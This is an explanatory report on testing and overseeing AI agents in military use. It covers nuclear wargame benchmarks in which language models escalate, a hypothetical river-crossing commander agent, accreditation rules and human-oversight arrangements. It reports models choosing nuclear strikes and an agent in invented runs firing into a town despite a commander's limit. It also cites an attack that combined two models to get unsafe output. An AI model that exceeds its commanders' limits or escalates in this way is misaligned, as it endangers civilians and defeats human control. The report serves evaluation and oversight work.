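The largest recent test of consistency is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the vendor Scale AI. Eight models answered each multiple-choice question about nuclear policy five times, with the options in random order. On questions about how far to escalate a crisis, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of cases.

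Even a model that gives its usual answer 90 per cent of the time will give it five times in a row only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵), so that figure is less alarming than it sounds. A more worrying result is that in 24 per cent of cases, the five answers included both a nuclear option (a threat or a strike) and a non-nuclear one. Consistent models are not necessarily restrained. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear strikes most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers. About 90 per cent of the time, five runs would not include an act that rare.

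The share of nuclear options depended heavily on which country the model advised. Averaged over all models, it was 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the share significantly for three of the eight models, by four to eight percentage points.

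Language can matter far more. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a country in the last round of a game. Only that country had nuclear weapons, the enemy could not retaliate, and launching won the game at once. Each model played each version 30 times. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese.

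In the version where the model's side was already winning, Touchent also instructed the model to think and write all its analysis in English. Claude's launch rate rose from 40 to 93 per cent. When the instruction specified Japanese instead, the rate was 37 per cent. Asking an agent to write out its reasoning may therefore change its decision, so an agent that receives this request during testing should also receive it in use.

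### Why do models escalate?

Panda and Reddie blame the training text for the escalation. The classic works on nuclear strategy deal with threats and resolve, and much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. The doubts they voice in private rarely appear in training data.

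Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming research at Stanford's Hoover Institution and worked on the study by Rivera and colleagues, has a similar suspicion. "The AI is always playing Curtis LeMay," she told Politico, as The Decoder reports, referring to an American general known for his aggressiveness during the Cold War. She added that her team does not really know why models seem to understand escalation but not de-escalation. In the podcast *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen*, Schneider and McSpadden (2026) discuss why models tend to escalate once the stakes become open-ended.

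The experiment by Rivera and colleagues provides some evidence for this explanation. One of their five models, GPT-4-Base, had been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7 per cent of its actions were nuclear, compared with none for the finished GPT-4. Its stated reason for one nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it." However, a model without this further training is erratic in many ways, so its choices may reflect poor instruction-following as much as the books in its training data.

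League and Dawson suggest that the cause is the objective the game sets, not the model's disposition. Touchent's results partly support them. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 per cent of English runs when launching was the only way to win, but never when the sides were level or its own was ahead. With the same objective and their side already ahead, however, Claude Sonnet launched in 40 per cent of English runs and GPT-5.2 in all of them, so the behaviour must also depend on the model.

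The list of actions could also cause escalation by offering a nuclear strike to a model that would not have suggested one. Including peaceful options isn't enough to prevent escalation, since all eight concessions in Payne's game went unused. Jensen and colleagues tested the effect of the list by adding "None of the above" to a sample of questions and asking for an alternative. For 28 of the 40 alternatives, at least one reviewer found a match with the model's usual answer. Of the other 12, eight moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards force. This suggests that the list has a modest effect on single answers, though the models still saw all the options before replying. The effect could be larger over a whole game.

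A model also loses nothing in a war. Payne suggests that leaders in real crises were afraid and that models reason about nuclear war without fear. Designers cannot easily make a model afraid, but they can build penalties into the game. In Touchent's game, where a strike carried no penalty, GPT-5.2 launched in 93 to 100 per cent of runs. It never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war in Payne's game, where the enemy could strike back and nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces. The games differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show whether the penalties caused the difference.

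These explanations are compatible. The most plausible reading of the evidence is that training gives models different tendencies, and that a game's objective and costs affect how often those tendencies lead to escalation. How much each contributes is still unknown.

### The experiment that would separate the explanations

League and Dawson propose using one fixed version of a model and one scenario, and varying two things: whether players choose from a list or write their own moves, and whether the game sets their goals or they set their own. They estimate that this would take a few hundred runs. Here are invented results for 100 runs of each combination:

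| Runs with nuclear use | Moves from a list | Moves in the player's own words |
|---|---|---|
| The game sets the goal | 61 | 58 |
| Players set their own goals | 9 | 6 |

These results would support League and Dawson, because they would show that the goal matters a great deal and the list hardly at all. If the left column were high and the right column low, the list would be the cause. If only the top-left number were high, escalation would need both a set goal and a list. If all four numbers were similarly high, neither would matter much, and the cause would more likely be the model or some other part of the scenario. Each comparison would have 200 runs on each side, enough to detect a difference of about ten percentage points.

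Two additions to the experiment would test the other explanations. To test whether consequences affect escalation, the researchers could repeat all four combinations with a version in which the enemy can retaliate and the game reports civilian deaths and counts them against the player. The effect of training text is harder to test because a prompt cannot undo a model's training. Researchers could take two copies of an open model, train one further on writing about concessions and ending wars, and train the other on the same amount of unrelated text. If only the first copy then escalated less, that would show that training text can change the tendency to escalate, but not that the original training text caused it.

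The referee has to stay the same throughout the experiment. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns of "escalation-through-adjudication", which can happen when language models in these games decide both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. A referee that describes a border patrol as an invasion could start a war that neither player wanted. Fixed rules are therefore safer than a language model as the referee for this experiment.

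### The procedure for an AI commander

The evaluator first fixes the model version and records everything else that could affect a decision, including the prompt, temperature, documents and tools. If the provider updates the model halfway through, the runs will come from two different agents. League and Dawson recommend storing the model locally or working closely with the vendor to prevent this. If the model is updated after the tests, the old results may no longer apply.

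Before the first run, the evaluator and the commander list the acts that count as grave. At the river, these could be ordering fire within 300 metres of the town, asking an ally to fire there, and abandoning the crossing without asking while vehicles are still waiting. An order counts even if the software blocks it, because the test measures what the agent tries to do. The evaluator should count threats, orders and random accidents separately, or the result will be as hard to interpret as Payne's 95 per cent.

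The runs should then cover several wordings of the same order. In this invented example, officers have agreed that five versions of the limit mean the same thing, and the agent plays 30 runs with each:

| Wording of the limit | Average vehicles across by 18:00 | Runs with a grave act |
|---|---|---|
| Fire nothing into the town | 391 | 0 |
| No fire into the built-up area | 392 | 0 |
| Keep all fire out of the town | 390 | 0 |
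| The town is off limits to our fire | 393 | 0 |
| Avoid firing into the town | 397 | 3 |

The agent shelled the town in 3 of the 150 runs, or 2 per cent, and all three used the same wording. The agent may read "avoid" in that wording as a preference, which the officers did not intend. If the wording made no difference, all three cases would fall under the same wording only about 4 per cent of the time, so the evaluator has good reason to run that version again. If all 150 runs had used the first wording, the evaluator would probably have seen no shelling. The average number of vehicles that got across does not reveal the problem, because it is highest for the wording that led the agent to shell the town.

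The agent should also play the other side, and the evaluator should swap the names of the two countries and change nothing else. Jensen and colleagues point out that a difference in the agent's decisions between real countries may reflect their doctrines. If the countries are invented and have the same forces and orders, swapping their names shouldn't affect the decision.

Each run needs a complete record of what the agent saw, said and ordered, because the final result may not show when things went wrong. Rivera and colleagues suggest pausing a game just before an escalating action and rerunning it from there. Suppose the agent orders fire into the town at 17:20 in one run. The evaluator restores the situation at 17:19 and lets the agent decide 50 times. If it gives the order 45 times, something in that situation triggers it, and the evaluator can go back further to find out how the agent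 got there. If it gives the order once, the order was a rare choice, and only a hard constraint is likely to stop it reliably.

The report should describe the worst runs in full alongside the averages. It also has to say how many runs there were, because if two agents are equally good, the worst of 500 runs by one will usually be worse than the worst of 50 by the other. A sponsor who compares two agents by their worst runs should run both the same number of times.

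### What crisis games can tell someone testing a tactical agent

The rates do not carry over to a battalion's agent, which has no nuclear weapons. A model that threatens nuclear war when playing a fictional president may be restrained with mortars, or the reverse. Tendencies don't carry over even from one area of nuclear policy to another. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, GLM and Gemini both refused to cooperate on arms control about 70 per cent of the time, but only GLM was among the models that chose nuclear options most often in a crisis. Jensen and colleagues advise testing the complete system separately, because its prompts, documents and tools may change its behaviour.

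Matlin argues that wargames, used as stress tests, can expose a model's failures but cannot show that it is safe for consequential use. A model that does well in a crisis game therefore still needs the tactical tests. A bad result is more informative because it suggests what to look for.

The methods carry over better, at least for agents built on language models. A reinforcement learner doesn't read orders, so rewording them has no effect on it. Many reinforcement learners also make the same choice every time in an identical situation, so 149 identical runs would provide no more information than one. For these agents, the evaluator should instead vary the starting positions, the timing of reports and the enemy's moves.

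The effect of deadlines is probably the most useful one to follow up in a tactical test, since most military orders contain a deadline. The evaluator could run the same river crossing with deadlines of 18:00 and 21:00, letting every run continue until its deadline. If the agent fires into the town only when vehicles are still waiting 20 minutes before the deadline, a test that stops at 17:00 will miss it.

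## Deciding what the tests permit and when approval should end

After these tests, someone must still decide whether the agent may be used. Richard and colleagues separate three jobs: testing produces data, evaluation judges the data against stated criteria, and an authority, usually outside the test organisation, decides whether to field the system. That authority also weighs need, cost and schedule, so the same results can justify using an agent in an exercise and rejecting it for a wartime headquarters.

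### The American and British rules

Under the US Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024), an authority accredits a model or simulation for a specific use. Users must describe that use in detail, stating what kind of problem they want to solve, how they will apply the model and what kind of output they need. The record must also identify the version, the sources and dates of the data, the criteria for acceptance, the known limitations and whoever approved the model.

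The instruction defines a model as any physical, mathematical or logical representation of an entity or process. It does not mention AI, but this definition is broad enough to include an agent that plays a commander. If the agent plays a foreign commander, the Defense Intelligence Agency, not the developer, has the final say on whether the simulation represents foreign forces validly.

A decision-support tool doesn't represent anyone, so the instruction fits it poorly. The department issued separate rules for operational testing in December 2024. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) covers the accreditation of simulations for operational tests. A tool that advises a real headquarters may come under both if part of its operational test takes place in a simulation.

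Britain similarly has separate policies for simulations and AI systems. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Policy for Modelling & Simulation (M&S)* (2023) governs simulations, and a specialist office checks them against it, according to the Defence M&S Office's *Defence Modelling and Simulation Coherence*. The ministry's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) governs AI systems. When AI moves from development to operational use, the senior officer responsible for AI in the receiving organisation must understand and accept the risk. The policy also requires a clear definition of the environment in which the AI has performed acceptably, and it forbids adopting AI that is too risky to assure.

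The British policy may be less strict in practice than it is on paper. Its cover note calls it in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Organisations that cannot yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how they will comply.

Older UK Government guidance preferred a judgement of "fitness for purpose" because it considered accrediting a method for a stated range of purposes "bureaucratic in ethos". For an AI agent, the extra paperwork is probably worth it, because without a stated range the next user can easily assume that the approval covers a new purpose.

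### Why approval for training does not carry over

Suppose a staff college has approved the river-crossing agent to play a battalion commander in exercises, and a division then wants it to propose crossing plans in a real operation. The college needs decisions that are plausible most of the time, because an instructor can stop the game after a bad one and the class may learn from it. The division needs plans that work even when reports are late and contradictory, and it could lose vehicles if a plan fails.

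The college's evidence concerns a simulated ford, so it cannot show that a plan would work at a real one. Under the British policy, a team that has demonstrated the AI's performance in one environment and wants to use it in another must analyse, understand and mitigate the differences. Older guidance from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, similarly requires test agencies to make their own assessment of a simulation before they use it in operational tests, even if the same simulation has already been used for another purpose.

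The training record is still useful to the division, mostly as a warning. If the agent shelled the town in a classroom exercise, the division has good reason to keep it out of a headquarters. A hundred good exercises would only justify starting to test it there.

### An assurance case for the river crossing

An assurance case consists of a claim about a system, the evidence for it, and the argument that links the two. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) adds that the claim must be about a defined use in a defined environment. Safety engineers have long used such cases. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, a public inquiry led the British offshore industry to adopt them formally.

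Suppose the developers claim that "the agent follows commander's intent" and cite results from the earlier kinds of test. The figures here are invented but realistic. The evaluator wrote 60 different anomalies for river crossings under one commander, and the agent played each one five times, for 300 runs. On the first run of each anomaly, the agent matched the intent in 45 cases (75 per cent). Officers who faced the same anomalies matched it in 36 (60 per cent). If the agent and the officers were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 4 per cent of the time. The agent never ordered fire into the town.

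To get from this evidence to the claim, the developers have to argue that

- the 60 anomalies resemble the situations the agent will meet,
- the simulation is accurate enough for crossings,
- the scorers judged the decisions correctly, and
- the agent in use will be the agent they tested.

The argument first fails with the anomalies. If the agent had a 1 per cent chance of ordering fire into the town in each run, 300 runs would miss this only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). But suppose it always shells the town after one kind of event, such as a report that the mayor is helping the enemy, and 2 per cent of possible anomalies are of that kind. A set of 60 anomalies would then include none of that kind about 30 per cent of the time (0.98⁶⁰), and playing each anomaly five times would not help.

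The other steps can fail too, so the claim could be false even if all the results are correct. The real ford may take longer to cross than the simulated one, and an agent that remembers earlier exercises may have changed since the evaluator tested it. The evidence also concerns only one commander and one kind of mission, while the claim covers all of them.

### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

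Richard and colleagues argue that this third part, the argument, is where the testing of military AI agents is weakest. They went through 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO organisations, and extracted 240 testing practices. They then worked out what each practice takes for granted about the system under test, and arrived at eight assumptions in four groups. The examples here apply them to the river-crossing agent:

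| Group | What testers assume | How the agent could break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability: testers can describe the system in advance | They can divide its behaviour into classes and sample each one | Two orders both move a company, but one leaves the bridge unguarded |
| | They know its inputs when they design the test | The agent decides which reports to request |
| | Its connections to other systems stay the same | Someone adds a drone feed after approval |
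| Stability: the description stays true | Repeated runs are independent samples of a stable process | The agent remembers the previous run |
| | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Its memory grows while its version number stays the same |
| | Its objective stays fixed | It starts to treat enemy losses as the aim |
| Composability: tests of the parts apply to the whole | Parts behave the same way once combined | A planning agent and a supply agent assume different crossing times |
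| Supervisability: a human can control the system | The operator understands the system and has time to intervene | Orders arrive faster than an officer can read them |

There is some experimental evidence against the assumption about combined parts, although not from a military system. Richard and colleagues cite work in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43 per cent of the time by combining two models that each produced it less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone.

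Richard and colleagues acknowledge that most of their analysis is reasoning about how agents are built, not a test of fielded ones. They also saw only public documents, so classified programmes may already have better methods. Their reasoning is sound, but it applies less to simulations than to live tools. In a simulation, the evaluator can restore several of the assumptions by clearing the agent's memory before every run, fixing its tools and controlling which reports it can request. The Pentagon has promised rigorous testing for Agent Network, a live tool, but freezing it in this way would remove much of its value, which comes largely from searching for information and keeping track of what it finds.

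### Claims narrow enough to support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record cannot support broad claims about a whole system, but narrower claims are possible if the methods behind them mature. They set out ten such claims, and four of their ideas are particularly useful for the river crossing.

A bounded mission envelope defines the role and conditions in which users may trust the agent. Richard and colleagues borrow the idea from self-driving cars, whose makers declare the weather, road types and speeds a car can handle and then draw test scenarios from that range. For the river-crossing agent, the envelope might cover a single battalion guarding a daylight crossing of up to 400 vehicles. War is harder to describe in advance than driving, and an enemy who learns the envelope's limits will try to push the agent outside them.

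The evaluator should judge the whole sequence of decisions as well as the result. Suppose that if the agent loses the bridge, it must ask before moving to the ford and wait ten minutes for an answer. If it moves at once and gets all 400 vehicles across by 18:00, the final count won't show that it broke this rule. A program can check the log for the loss, the request, the wait and the move, in that order, however the agent worded its messages. Judging open-ended reasoning is harder. In the first benchmark that compared language-model judges with experts on such sequences, none of the judges did well on every type of task. Richard and colleagues would therefore use these judges to explore and sort results, not to certify an agent.

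Limits enforced in software can support a stronger claim than test runs can, because the claim is about the checking program and not the agent. Engineers may be able to prove mathematically that the program passes no fire order aimed within 300 metres of the town. After that, the program only has to compare each proposed order with the rule. They could not prove in the same way that the battalion will "remain able to defend", because the phrase is too vague.

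Repeated runs with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory show how much results normally vary, which provides a range for later comparison. An overall average isn't enough, because an agent that succeeds in 90 per cent of all runs might fail every run that involves one particular anomaly.

Richard and colleagues make no claims about supervisability because it depends on the operator and the system together, so the evidence has to come from studies with people, which their review did not cover. They call this the largest remaining gap. It matters for any assurance case that relies on an officer to approve each order, because the officer's presence is not evidence that he or she would catch a bad one. They also leave open how much variation is acceptable, which they consider a question for the authority that fields the system.

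### Rewriting "the agent follows commander's intent"

The evidence for the river-crossing agent could support a claim like this:

> Version 3 of the agent may play a battalion commander in training simulations of daylight river crossings, under this commander's orders. It starts each run with an empty memory and uses only the map and the message log. It matched the commander's intent in 75 per cent of 60 anomalies, compared with 60 per cent for officers. It never ordered fire into the town in 300 runs, and software blocks such orders. This approval ends on 30 June 2027, or earlier if any of the listed changes occurs.

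| Part of the claim | What supports it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "Version 3", "an empty memory", "only the map and the message log" | The evaluator fixed all three for every run | Later versions, agents that remember, and other tools |
| "training simulations of daylight river crossings" | All 60 anomalies were of this kind | Real rivers, night crossings and other missions |
| "this commander's orders" | The commander recorded acceptable decisions before the runs | Other commanders, and wordings of the order that nobody tested |
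| "75 per cent of the time" | Two people scored the decision and the reason separately | Harm: the figure does not show how bad the mismatches were |
| "never ordered fire into the town" | Complete logs of 300 runs | Kinds of event that the evaluator did not think of |
| "software blocks such orders" | Tests or a proof of the checking program | Orders that the program does not recognise as fire orders |

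The approval should also list the wordings of the order that passed, because one of the five in the earlier example led to shelling.

The narrow claim also includes the failure rate, which the original claim omitted. A commander who reads that the agent "follows commander's intent" is unlikely to expect it to miss that intent in one anomaly out of four. That rate may be tolerable in a classroom, particularly as the officers did worse. The British policy allows a similar argument when AI replaces a human decision: that the risk is no greater than before. The authority would still have to read the agent's 15 mismatches, because one of them might be more harmful than all 24 of the officers' mismatches.

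### What ends an approval

The narrow claim describes a particular agent in a particular setting, so a change to either can end the approval. The authority should list these changes in advance, along with the tests that each would require:

| Change | Example | What the evaluator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The provider replaces the underlying language model | Repeat all the agent's runs. The anomalies, the commander's record and the officers' results remain usable |
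| Accumulated memory | The agent remembers 20 exercises in which the enemy came from the south | Compare it with a copy that has no such memory, then clear the memory or retest |
| New tool | The agent gains access to a drone feed | Test the agent with the tool, including false and missing images |
| New theatre | A different river, enemy and set of allies | Check the simulation again and write new anomalies with experts who know the region |
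| Set date | 30 June 2027 | Review everything, even if nobody has noticed a change |

The British policy requires tests of old behaviour as well as new after an update, because an AI system that learns something new can lose an ability it had. An evaluator who tested only the improved handling of fords might miss that the agent had stopped reporting when the bridge was closed.

Changes in a system's memory are the easiest of these to overlook. Richard and colleagues give the example of a system that maintains a picture of the sea around a group of ships. An officer who comes on watch inherits the system's earlier guesses mixed with its observations, and cannot tell them apart. The software version has not changed since the test, so nothing prompts anyone to check the system again.

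One of their remedies is to keep a frozen copy of the agent as the authority approved it, and regularly give the copy some of the inputs the fielded agent received. If the copy guards both approaches to the bridge and the fielded agent guards only the southern one, the fielded agent's accumulated memory is the likely cause.

It is hard to decide how large a difference should end the approval. Suppose that at approval the agent correctly judged when to ask for guidance in 90 per cent of runs. The evaluator now tests it on 50 fresh situations a month and suspends it if it gets ten or more wrong. An agent that hasn't changed would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of failing each month, and a 26 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. An agent that had declined to 80 per cent would still have about a 44 per cent chance of passing each month. Testing more situations would reduce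 both errors, but someone has to decide which is worse. Richard and colleagues list the choice of such thresholds as an unsolved problem. They also warn that a monitor which keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour can miss a slow decline, so the evaluator should keep the original results for comparison.

An expiry date for approval guards against undetected changes, including changes in how people use the agent. The American instruction requires validation throughout a model's life but sets no expiry date, so the authority has to choose one. Six months seems reasonable for a training agent whose memory is cleared before each run, and perhaps one month for a live tool that retains everything.

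### Who should renew or withdraw it

The person who renews an approval should answer for what happens when people use the agent, not for delivering it on time. For the training agent, this could be the head of the staff college. For operational systems in Britain, the responsible AI officers are natural candidates. UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* reports that every major organisation in the Ministry of Defence has appointed one.

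Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare*, a policy paper from a vendor of such tools, proposes that DOT&E and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office be responsible for the standards for evaluating AI in wargames and planning. DOT&E is a sensible choice because testing is its job, but the AI office would have conflicting duties. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the Pentagon's AI strategy memo requires that office to set measures of how fast the department deploys AI, with monthly reports on the results. An office under that pressure should not decide whether a fast deployment was good enough.

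Withdrawing an approval should be much easier than renewing it. Any commander or instructor who uses the agent should be able to suspend it at once, without proving a fault. Only the authority should be able to renew the approval, and only after reading new evidence from testers who do not report to the developer. If the authority has not renewed the approval by the set date, it should lapse.

### Can approval keep up with monthly updates?

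All this may seem far too slow for software that changes every month. Under the strategy memo issued in January 2026, vendors should be able to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. The memo makes this "a primary procurement criterion", as quoted in Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth counts barriers in testing and evaluation among "operational risks". Hegseth also set up a team that can waive requirements not set by law. The accreditation instruction is departmental policy, so the team could presumably waive it.

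Delaying an update can leave a worse agent in use. If a new version of the river-crossing agent would match the intent in 85 per cent of anomalies and the approved version matches it in 75 per cent, the delay causes, on average, one avoidable mismatch in every ten anomalies. But nobody knows whether the new version is better until someone has tested it. If each monthly update had a 5 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault, a unit that installed every update untested would have a 46 per cent chance of at least one such fault within a year (1 − 0.95¹²). *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities* (2026) also treats the fast pace of change as a reason for more continuous validation.

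A retest is also much quicker than the first test, because the anomalies, the commander's record, the officers' results and the checks of the simulation already exist. A computer might complete 300 new runs overnight. If a language model sorts the decisions first, an expert might have to read only 90 of them, which would take 15 hours at ten minutes each. The evaluator should replace some of the anomalies each time, or the developers will gradually tune the agent to a test they know.

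Some changes need no retest if the authority has approved them in advance. Richard and colleagues point to American medical regulators, who let manufacturers agree a limited range of future modifications to a device. For the river-crossing agent, the range might include a new map display but not a new language model. The American instruction also allows the effort to vary with the importance and risk of the decision, so a training opponent could be changed after an overnight test, while a change to a staff tool would take longer.

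*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) argues that defence needs both speed and rigour. It attributes the slow adoption of many AI tools partly to uncertainty about how to test and assure them. If that is right, a clear list of claims and the evidence required for them could save time, because developers would know from the start what they had to show.

The 30-day rule may also leave more room for testing than it seems to. Holland & Knight describes arrangements that enable deployment within 30 days, which would let a headquarters keep its approved version until the new one passes. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* instead describes a mandate to get the models to the troops in that time. Even under that reading, a headquarters could run both versions on the same reports without acting on the new one's output.

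These replies are more convincing for training agents than for live tools. Replayed simulations cannot show how a new version handles the reports of a real headquarters, and an operational test with trained crews can easily take more than a month to arrange, so a headquarters may have to skip most updates and adopt perhaps two a year. It would often be a few months behind the newest model, and its contract would have to require the vendor to keep the approved version running.

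## Arranging human oversight in operational use

Even an agent that has passed its tests will sometimes make a bad decision. In training simulations, the river-crossing agent missed its commander's intent in a quarter of the anomalies. If a division later approved a similar agent for a real crossing, somebody in the headquarters would have to catch its bad decisions before they reached the troops. Whether anyone could do so depends largely on how much the agent is allowed to do before a person reviews its decisions.

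### Four arrangements

In the most cautious arrangement, the agent only advises, and a human writes and issues the order. Alternatively, the agent can prepare each order and send it once a human approves it. A human can also approve a whole plan, which the agent then carries out within set limits. In the loosest arrangement, the agent acts while a human watches and can stop it.

| Arrangement | Time it needs | Can anyone undo a mistake? | Communications | Testing it needs first |
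|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent only advises | Enough for the staff to rework the plan | Suits decisions that nobody can undo | The headquarters' ordinary links | Enough to show that it saves more work than it causes |
| A human approves each action | Enough to check and refuse every action | Suits decisions that nobody can undo, if the human really checks | A working link for every action | Tests of the agent and the approver together |
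| A human approves a plan with limits | A lot beforehand, little during the operation | Suits actions whose worst result within the limits is tolerable | Can survive interruptions | Many anomalies, and tests of the software that enforces the limits |
| A human watches and can stop it | Enough to notice a mistake and stop it before it does harm | Suits actions that units can reverse | An unbroken link, or a safe default when it breaks | Nearly as much as an agent that acts alone |

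Writers on weapons usually describe a human as "in the loop" or "on the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches "in the loop" roughly to weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected, and "on the loop" to weapons that an operator supervises. Neither term fits an approved plan well, because the human makes the main decision beforehand and may be out of contact afterwards.

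Human oversight also depends as much on orders as on engineering. According to Just Security, Anduril marketed its Altius drones as needing only an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each target. A headquarters can likewise tighten oversight without changing the software, but it can also loosen it in a busy week without repeating the tests.

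A human who watches can prevent harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to send the stop < time until the harm.

Suppose the agent orders mortar fire and the first rounds land 60 seconds later. The watching officer takes 20 seconds to notice the order, 45 to check the target on the map and 10 to send the stop, which arrives 15 seconds too late. Watching suits movement much better than fire, because the same officer could easily recall a company that needs ten minutes to drive to the ford.

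Another weakness of this arrangement is that when an officer sends no stop order, it may mean either that the officer is content with what the agent is doing or that the radio has failed. The headquarters can have the agent halt whenever the link drops, but an enemy who discovers this can stop the battalion by jamming its radios. An approved plan is less vulnerable to a lost link, because the human made the decision while the link still worked.

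Approved plans go out of date. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the approval covers hunting for them one by one. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) has a rule for autonomous weapons that would also suit plans. The weapons must complete an attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else end it or get more input from the operator.

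The testing column matters because no oversight arrangement can make up for not knowing how the agent performs. A tool that only advises may be useful even if a third of its suggestions are bad, as long as the staff can easily spot the bad ones. An officer who approves each action needs to know which kinds of action the agent tends to get wrong. Richard and colleagues point out that operators can adjust how far they rely on a system only if someone has established how well it normally performs.

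### The arrangements at the river

A headquarters need not choose one arrangement for the whole agent. At the river, the decisions differ enough to justify using all four:

| Decision | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Where the battalion defends before the crossing starts | The agent advises | The staff has hours, and later decisions depend on the positions |
| Firing at targets well away from the town | A human approves each action | Nobody can recall a shell |
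| Moving to the ford if the enemy destroys the bridge | A human approves the move in advance | There is no time to ask |
| Sending a few vehicles to the road junction | A human watches and can stop it | The vehicles can turn round |
| Firing within 300 metres of the town | None, because software blocks the order | The commander has prohibited it |

Approving the move to the ford in advance solves most of the timing problem found in the engineers' measurements. Suppose the leading company takes ten minutes to reach the ford and secure it. If the agent loses the bridge at 15:30 and first waits ten minutes for an answer, the crossing restarts at 15:50, and at 95 vehicles an hour about 14 vehicles are still on the near bank at 18:00. If the commander has already approved the move, the crossing restarts at 15:40 and the last vehicle crosses at 17:59.

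One minute of slack is too little for a real plan. The commander could gain more time by posting a platoon at the ford beforehand. Staffs think of improvements like this when they discuss contingencies before the battle. The approval should also list the facts it depends on. If a patrol reports enemy troops at the ford, or the water rises, the approval lapses and the agent has to ask for a new one.

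Approving each fire order is harder to sustain. If the enemy attacks in strength, the agent might propose 40 fire missions an hour. At two minutes per check, one officer would need 80 minutes to check an hour's proposals. The headquarters could add a second officer, or the commander could approve fire in advance on a defined part of the far bank until 16:00. If the officer were simply told to check faster, they would still approve each order but would no longer check it properly.

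### What the Pentagon promises

The Pentagon promises an arrangement close to the most cautious one in its press release *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The agents are meant to give commanders clear options "within seconds". The release says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, dates the announcement to 25 June 2026 and reports that the agents will also support operational planning.

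The release describes how soon options appear, in seconds, but gives no minimum time for a commander to consider them. The promise about selection is also narrower than it sounds, because an agent that turns thousands of reports into four options has already discarded most of the possibilities. The commander chooses among the four, but nobody has approved the agent's selection of them.

Supervising one such tool may be manageable. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, an intelligence security official not directly affiliated with the programme describes many defence offices deploying agents and people building their own. The official thought it would be a major challenge to track how every agent performs and, as Defense One puts it, nearly impossible to govern them all. If agents pass work to one another, a commander may not know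 which agent produced an option or how well that agent has been tested.

### Rules that cover weapons but not plans

The best-known American rule on human judgement, Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive allows autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them, but three senior officials must approve most of them before formal development and three must approve them again before fielding. Weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected are exempt from this review, as are supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks.

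The directive leaves "appropriate" undefined. Just Security cites a 2016 American statement to the United Nations, which said the vagueness is deliberate because the right level depends on the circumstances. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the latest edition for missing the chance to clarify the term. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 rewrite added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits on developing such weapons.

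For an AI commander, the directive's scope matters more than its wording. The directive explicitly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover a tool that drafts a crossing plan. It probably does not cover software that proposes targets for a human to approve either, although Just Security finds it unclear where this kind of AI belongs. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should cover the software that commands weapons as well as the weapons themselves. But its proposed definition applies only to agents that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would exclude a tool whose options an officer approves, however quickly, though CSIS also writes that it wants to include any agent whose actions can lead to a kill.

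In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, but no revised text appears to be public.

The memorandum covers all AI in national security, including planning tools. It requires controllability, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Any of the four arrangements could meet this requirement. The memorandum also holds commanders accountable at every level, but the obligations in that passage concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. It doesn't specify who must check a machine's plan.

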